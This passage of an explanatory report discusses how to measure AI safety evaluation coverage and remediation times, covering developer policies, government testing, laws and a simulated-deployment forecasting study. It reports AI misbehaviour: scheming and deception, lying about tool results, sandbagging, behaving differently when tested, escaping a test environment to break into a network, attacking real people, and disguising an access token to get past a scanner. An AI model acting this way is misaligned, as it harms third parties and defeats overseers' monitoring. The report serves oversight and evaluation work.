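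Even seven may be too few. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which all of Anthropic's large business customers can use without direct access to the model. A new version of that product would also be a release.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November, at the end of the period, the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A full quarter with no releases would leave coverage undefined, as at the Department of Health and Human Services. Showing this on a dashboard as 0%, or carrying forward last quarter's 100%, would mislead the board at a time when the company was being unusually cautious.

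### Partial evaluations

Developers often test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, because outside testers and slow experiments have to start before the final version exists. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported criticism of OpenAI for running safety tests on earlier checkpoints than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the tested checkpoints were basically identical to the models it launched. That may have been true, but small changes in training can matter a great deal.

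A test of an early version of a model can't count as an evaluation of the version that ships, because further training can remove a dangerous tendency or introduce one. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic traced much of the trouble to a mistake in training, corrected it and released a later version. The early test was still very useful, since it found a serious problem while there was time to fix it.

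Repeating every test on the final version, as the strict count requires, would be the safest rule, but a slow one. A developer could reasonably decide in advance which tests it must repeat after each kind of change. A new filter might require only the safeguard tests, while further training would also require the alignment tests. Without such a rule, the developer has to judge whether the final version is "basically identical" to the tested one while under pressure to launch.

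Outside testers often have too little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The pre-release access it describes ranges from none to more than 20 working days. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and debug them. In a short evaluation, they may miss an ability the model has.

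The type of access matters too. Testers with black-box access can only send requests and read the answers, while those with white-box access can also examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and that a large jump in capability might justify white-box access.

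Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. A five-day test and a five-week test would count equally toward evaluation coverage, so reports should give the number of working days and the kind of access alongside the percentage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a more thorough arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun to use this arrangement.

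Developers may also skip tests because a new model resembles one they have already tested. Anthropic's policy allows it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across chemical and biological evaluations, which supports giving the two similar ratings. It also shows the limits of this approach, because Anthropic's overall conclusion on misalignment referred to a risk report from August, before the model's release.

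But Anthropic had also tested Opus 5.5 directly, and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The test ran the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards that customers would have. If the company had relied on the similarity in biology and skipped this test, it would have missed the difference. A developer that groups models should therefore say which results it measured on the new model and which it carried over, and only the measured results should count towards a full evaluation unless the policy explicitly allows otherwise.

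### Internal use as an uncounted release

Developers' own staff often use a model before the public does, sometimes to write code or run experiments with access to sensitive systems. This internal deployment is also a release, and it belongs in the denominator of coverage if it is high-risk. A developer that evaluates all five of its high-risk public models, but only one of three other high-risk models that it uses internally, has 75% coverage (6 ÷ 8). If it counts only public launches, it can report 100%.

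The frameworks differ in how they cover internal use. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the capability frontier. However, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

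Anthropic includes an internal model in its risk reports if the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those in earlier reports. It must include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it decides between reports that an internal model meets this description, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start with that decision, so employees may already have been using the model for weeks.

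This deadline is for publication, and an internal review can come earlier. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a section on a review process before internal deployment and another on the report's coverage of unreleased models. It also mentions a "Model 2", which outsiders can't match to a public launch from the name alone. For outsiders to calculate coverage, the company would need to publish at least the number of internal models in use and, for each one, the dates when staff first had access and when the review finished. It could do this without naming the models.

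OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows why a public launch can be too late to start measuring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards. It had also suspended many experiments after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

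OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and only then extended a new monitoring requirement to every use of the model with tools. A coverage figure based on public launches would have shown nothing that month, although the most important decisions were about an unreleased model.

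In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment. This suggests that a better count would treat staff use and customer access as two releases, each with its own required tests. A developer could then have full coverage for the customer launch but a poor record for internal deployment.

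### How outside reviewers score the developers

No outside body publishes a coverage rate for these companies. Two studies give them scores that a reader could mistake for one.

For the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Five companies also answered a survey, which included questions on internal deployment. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators and judged the companies against absolute standards. The overall scores are averages of these grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

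The area closest to evaluation coverage is risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests, pre-deployment access for outside testers and independent review of the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because of its broader tests and its work with outsiders. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four companies failed. The grades measure the quality of assessments of each company's current flagship models, so a developer could release other models untested and keep its grade in this area.

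*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' written commitments against 65 weighted criteria, adapted partly from aviation and nuclear power, for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores partly reflect a standard that nobody in the industry yet meets. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

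Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. They conclude that this makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. If a company says it will run a test "as appropriate," a skipped test can't be counted as missing, so it can never lower the coverage rate.

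Few companies had committed to having anyone check their coverage figures. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who would normally verify such a figure. Anthropic now promises an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could compare the dates of tests and releases, which is most of the work of calculating coverage, but would not assess whether the company's conclusions about risk were right.

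## Government testing and the laws on evaluation before release

Outside reviewers can grade only what developers show them. Governments can go further by testing models themselves or by legally requiring developers to assess them before release. Both approaches create records that could be mistaken for measures of evaluation coverage or repair times.

### More than 40 evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, tests advanced models for the US government. It concentrates on national security risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Developers take part by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports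 that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Nobody outside the government can turn that number into a coverage rate, because NIST doesn't publish how many releases CAISI should have tested. It's also unclear how many released models CAISI tested beforehand. The agreements allow tests after release as well as before, and some of the models may never reach the public. If CAISI tested one model for hacking and again for biology, it may have counted two evaluations.

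Suppose that 10 of 40 evaluations came after release, 6 were of models that never shipped, and the other 24 tested 12 releases twice each. CAISI would have tested 12 releases before they shipped. That would be 80% of the five developers' high-risk releases if they made 15 in that period, or 30% if they made 40. Either figure would cover only government testing, not the other tests that a developer's own policy requires.

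CAISI mostly publishes results for models from companies other than the five with agreements. The assessments NIST has listed since April 2026 concern Chinese models.

Whether an evaluation counts as pre-release can depend on the definition of a release. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. CAISI, which is part of NIST, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The assessment came a week after the launch but four days before the target date for the weights. The later date arguably matters more, because a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

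The Kimi K3 assessment was also partial. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests and based its overall score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in those tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. In a separate simulation of a company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

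The UK institute also depends on developers' cooperation, though its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million. US officials have reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from it. If developers agreed, the share of releases tested in Britain would fall even with no change in the companies' own testing.

### The unpublished US framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order rules out any mandatory licence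 or approval.

On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that outsiders don't know which models the framework includes, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be.

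Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". An open model would therefore never be counted in the denominator of evaluation coverage, however good it was at hacking.

The voluntary design has a similar effect because developers choose whether to ask the government if a model is covered, and a model whose maker never asks may never be counted. Suppose eight closed models would meet the threshold, developers submit five and the government tests all five. The official rate would be 100%, but the true rate would be 5 ÷ 8, or 63%. Counting two equally capable open models as well would lower it to 50%. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of such gaps if major developers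 decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

It also warned that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a two-day review would satisfy it.

Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, since detailed descriptions of the tests could help a developer train a model to pass them, or show an attacker which skills matter. The government could still publish the number of covered models and the number it tested in time without describing the tests. It could also let someone else check the NSA's decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors.

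### US testing at the end of 2026

CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a presidential order in September told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

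Publication has not stopped entirely. NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and guidance on AI incidents from October. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes a narrower change, in which the center stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In June, after reports of a broader order to stop publishing test findings, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the center publish its research where possible.

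According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. A complete count of government testing would have to combine the center's records with the classified assessments under the June order, counting each model only once.

The White House has meanwhile put more of the responsibility on companies. On 29 September, six of them signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary promise to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies at a follow-up meeting on 3 December as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire an external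 auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

These milestones mention monitoring model safety, but not a coverage rate. OpenAI has also given four organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine selected models, including some unreleased ones. This could make the evaluations much better, but it would not show how many releases were never evaluated.

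### What the laws require before release

Three laws go beyond voluntary testing. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them, though Meta declined to sign it in 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

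All three use the amount of computation in training to decide which models matter most.

| Rules | What triggers the duty | Modified models | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | More than 10²⁵ operations in training creates a presumption of "systemic risk". Signatories of the code must finish a full risk assessment before release. | The developer's later versions usually belong to the same model, but a change that undermines the safety case needs a new assessment before it ships. | The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Purely internal use can fall outside the duties. Models similar to ones already judged safe can skip outside evaluation. |
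| California's SB 53 | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a report by the day of release. | A "substantially modified" version needs its own report. | Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less don't have to summarise risk assessments. Access given mainly for testing is not a release. |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's | Academic research at universities |

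A computation threshold is easy to check, but it is a crude substitute for a risk tier because a small model trained on a larger one's answers can gain much of the larger model's ability with far less computation and stay below the threshold.

California's law also requires less testing than the table might suggest. A large developer must publish its own safety framework, follow it and summarise the resulting assessments when it releases a model, but the law doesn't prescribe any test. The vague promises that Stelling and colleagues found in such frameworks therefore weaken the legal duty too.

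Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report came out about three weeks after the model. A large developer that did this today with a model above California's threshold would miss the state's deadline. The EU code, however, allows a delay of up to 15 working days, or three weeks, if the developer acts in good faith and submits an interim report on time. The EU report goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, so the public might not see it.

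Evaluation coverage depends on whether modified models count as separate releases. Suppose a developer trains one large model, ships five versions of it, each with further training, and fails to assess one. If all five counted as "substantially modified" under California's SB 53, coverage would be 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the five would normally count as one model, so coverage could only be 0% or 100%. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer initially decides how many releases it has.

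Under the EU code, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on quick capability tests, and the developer must know of no difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. The developer still has to do its own evaluation.

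The exemption is a sensible way to save outside testers' time, but it relies on the developer noticing the relevant difference, and for Claude Opus 5.5 that took a direct test. The code applies the exemption one risk at a time, so a release might need outside testers for hacking but not for biology.

### Deadlines for reporting, not for fixing

These laws set deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the authorities but not for fixing its cause, though companies have a general duty to manage risk. By contrast, US federal agencies have deadlines for patching certain known software flaws.

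| Rules | Event | Deadline | What it tells someone measuring remediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company learns that its model was involved | A possible start date for the clock |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days, same start | Same |
| EU code | A death | 10 days, same start | Same |
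| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days, same start | Same |
| EU code | An incident that remains unresolved | An update at least every 4 weeks | That the incident is still open, and its age |
| EU code | A resolved incident | Final report within 60 days of resolution | An end date, though "resolved" need not mean a confirmed fix |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | How quickly the company raised the alarm |
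| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | The date of the incident, but not of the repair |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the company learns of it | How quickly the company reported |

Companies that haven't signed the EU code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act itself.

A company might learn on day 0 that its model contributed to a death and resolve the problem on day 90. Under the EU code, it must report by day 10, send updates by days 38 and 66, and file a final report by day 150. It could meet every deadline and still have a remediation time of 90 days. A company that fixed the same problem on day 2 could also report on day 10, so the two would have the same average reporting time.

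The EU's series of reports would let the AI Office estimate remediation times and the ages of open incidents. California's reports wouldn't, because they don't have to include the date of any repair. They must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. From 2027 the state will publish annual summaries with the companies' names removed.

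Incidents are also much rarer than critical findings. If a red team finds before release that a model gives usable instructions for a pathogen, that is a critical finding, but nobody has been harmed and no reporting deadline applies. An average based on reported incidents would leave out most of the problems that pre-release testing is meant to find.

Even a dramatic failure may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in might qualify under a separate category, for models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but that category excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke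 it. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, calling the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The voluntary guidance that NIST and two security agencies published in October uses a broader definition. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security. Injury isn't necessary, and near-misses have their own category. But the definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, so the customer-service assistant that followed a hidden instruction and sent out a customer's address would not count, although its weakness might be critical.

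A government can also force a company to act at once, but the resulting dates are no better a measure of how quickly a flaw is fixed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials later said the reason was a narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

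The 18 days of restrictions aren't a remediation time because they ran from the order, not from the discovery of the jailbreak, until officials were satisfied. Anthropic and the department negotiated in private, so the dates don't show whether the company removed the weakness, made it harder to exploit or persuaded officials that it was minor. In August, five senators asked the administration to publish its criteria for lifting such restrictions, including how it tells an isolated jailbreak from a weakness that a company can fix.

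## Simulated deployment: whether a completed evaluation predicts behaviour after release

An organisation with 100% evaluation coverage has tested every high-risk release, but coverage doesn't measure whether the tests predicted behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked this for four OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI and had access to records of real ChatGPT conversations, so they could forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then count how often it did.

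### How the simulation works

Most pre-release tests use prompts that someone wrote or picked because they were likely to cause trouble. Such prompts can show that a failure is possible, but a 5% failure rate on the hardest prompts says little about the rate in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues start from ordinary use instead:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete the rest.
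2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. An AI grader checks the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast, so 20 flagged replies in 100,000 gives a forecast of 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

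The same grader produces both the predicted and the observed rates, so a good forecast means only that the two rates agree. If the grader misses half of all lies, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the versions that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing facts. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the only ones the researchers made without seeing the outcomes. They reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

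### Forecasts against outcomes

The study compared the simulation with two baselines. One was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was the assumption that each new model would misbehave at the same rate as the one before it.

Simulation was best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. For the nine kinds of harmful content that Challenging Prompts also covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test couldn't predict a rise or a fall. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, a much smaller gap based on very few cases.

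Forecasting the actual rate is harder. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The correlation sounds better than it is, because invented facts are always far more common than extremist content, and a forecast that simply repeated last time's rates would probably correlate well too. Some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies, show the range:

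| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Forecast wrong by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

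The forecast accurately predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which the previous model's record gave no reason to expect. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had searched for something, was wrong. Anyone who had treated it as a retest would have concluded that the problem was nearly gone, when its real rate was about to triple.

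Across all 20 categories, simulation predicted no better than assuming no change. It was closer for 11, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an advantage). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less, but nobody knows before release which categories will change by that much.

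To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. Any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the artificial setting, which explained most of the largest errors. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5× with a perfect copy of the real setting. They attribute the setting's effect mainly to a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging, but the corrected version still needs to be tested with its own forecast.

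Timing also weakens the result. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the method and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts were blind but came too late to count as a pre-release test under the strict rule for evaluation coverage. The March forecasts beat Challenging Prompts on average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The final comparison gives p = 0.047, but it includes corrections made after the outcomes were known, and Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation.

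The audit for new misbehaviour has one retrospective success. It would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. That shows the audit can find a fairly common problem.

### Coverage of releases and coverage of situations

Evaluation coverage records whether the organisation tested each model it released, not how much real use resembles the tests. An organisation can therefore test every model and still cover little of how its models are used.

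Suppose two banks each release four high-risk customer assistants in a year and complete every test their policies require. Both report evaluation coverage of 4 ÷ 4, or 100%. Customers use the assistants in the same five ways, but the banks' tests differ.

| Situation | Share of use | In Bank A's tests? | In Bank B's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions in English | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Questions in other languages | 20% | No | Yes |
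| Long conversations | 15% | No | Yes |
| Questions about an uploaded document | 15% | No | Yes |
| Moving money between accounts | 10% | No | No |
| **Coverage of situations** | | **40%** | **90%** |

Bank B is ahead, but its 90% could be misleading. Suppose serious failures occur once in 100,000 uses in the first four situations and 50 times in 100,000 when the assistant moves money. In a million uses, there would be 9 failures in the situations Bank B tested and 50 in the one it didn't test, so a tenth of the uses would account for 85% of the failures. A report on situation coverage therefore has to list the untested situations as well as give a percentage.

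Simulated deployment is a good way to raise this second kind of coverage, because a random sample of real conversations includes ordinary situations in proportion to how often they occur, without anyone having to think of them. But it covers only what is in the sample, and Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, business accounts, developers' direct use of the models, the Codex programming tool, and users who hadn't allowed their data to be used to improve models. In the banking example, the uploaded documents would be missing.

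Outsiders don't have access to a company's conversations, so the researchers substituted WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had each of three models answer 100,000 of them. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data, and were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. An outside auditor could use this method to roughly check a developer's figures, at least for chat.

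### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness limits any pre-release test, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would after release. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test, searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task.

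| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures, so the separate copy would have labelled at most about 14% of them as tests. This is a large improvement, but the case was fairly easy because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model would continue from an older model's replies.

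Newer models more often consider that they might be in a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also covered this result in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The test would count the same towards evaluation coverage if the figure had been zero.

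AISI's conclusions mainly concern monitoring, in which one AI system reviews the actions and written reasoning of another. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI argues that oversight during use matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. It still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

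A model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway, so the 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the test results were wrong. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a narrower measure, which was whether there were signs inside the model that awareness had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of the audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody knows which way to adjust the test scores.

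In an OpenAI study from November, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and at similar moments in real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and only 5% to 23% of real ones. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61% of the runs where they guessed correctly, but in only 23% of those where they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the task. The match between test and real cases was approximate, and six models is a small sample. Still, the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, so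 the test remained useful for ranking them.

A model that recognises it is being evaluated can hide its abilities as well as bad behaviour. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, for example to improve its chances of release. The company is making its tests more realistic but doesn't rely on realism alone.

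A model's belief that it is being tested can also become an excuse for ignoring a bad result. During a test by the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reruns, it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the setting was simulated. Such a failure should therefore go into the list of findings at its full severity.

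### Rare events, new uses and long tasks

A random sample is poor at finding rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of including one, while a service handling 100 million would have about ten. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations, which found no new kind of misbehaviour, has a similar limit. It assumed that reviewers would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations, so it could reliably rule out only types more frequent than about 3 in 100,000. Red teams and other adversarial tests remain necessary for anything rarer. OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which keep altering a task until the model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records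 to replace lost data.

Old conversations can't show how people will use a new ability. If a new model is the first that can run a company's accounts, nobody will have asked its predecessor to do so, and the request won't appear in any sample of old conversations. Use also shifts after release. Misbehaviour rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between successive models, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. GPT-5.4's real rates were measured from days 7 to 21 after its release, so they may not describe its behaviour three months later.

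Long tasks are the hardest to simulate, because an agent may make hundreds of calls to other software, and each result depends on the state of files and networks at that moment. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the software's responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past software responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated version of the same session and tried to identify the real one. When the simulating model had none of these resources, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the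 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the sessions looked real to GPT-5.4, the judge. A stronger model may notice more, and OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistent responses from simulated software can still reveal that a session is a test. The experiment also produced forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not compare them with the model's later behaviour.

Some failures become visible only over a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had released to a limited group of its own staff. When a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program was running. Each step could look harmless by itself. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had missed this kind of behaviour, so the company paused access, wrote new tests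 based on the failures and added a monitor that follows the entire session. When it replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

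## Software patching: deadlines, averages and the findings that stay open

MTTR measures how quickly an organisation fixes the findings from pre-release testing. Computer security teams have tracked repair times for far longer than AI developers have, and the US government has set deadlines for some repairs since 2015. Experience in computer security shows that the number of unfixed flaws can grow several times over even when a typical repair takes no longer than before.

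### Deadlines based on severity

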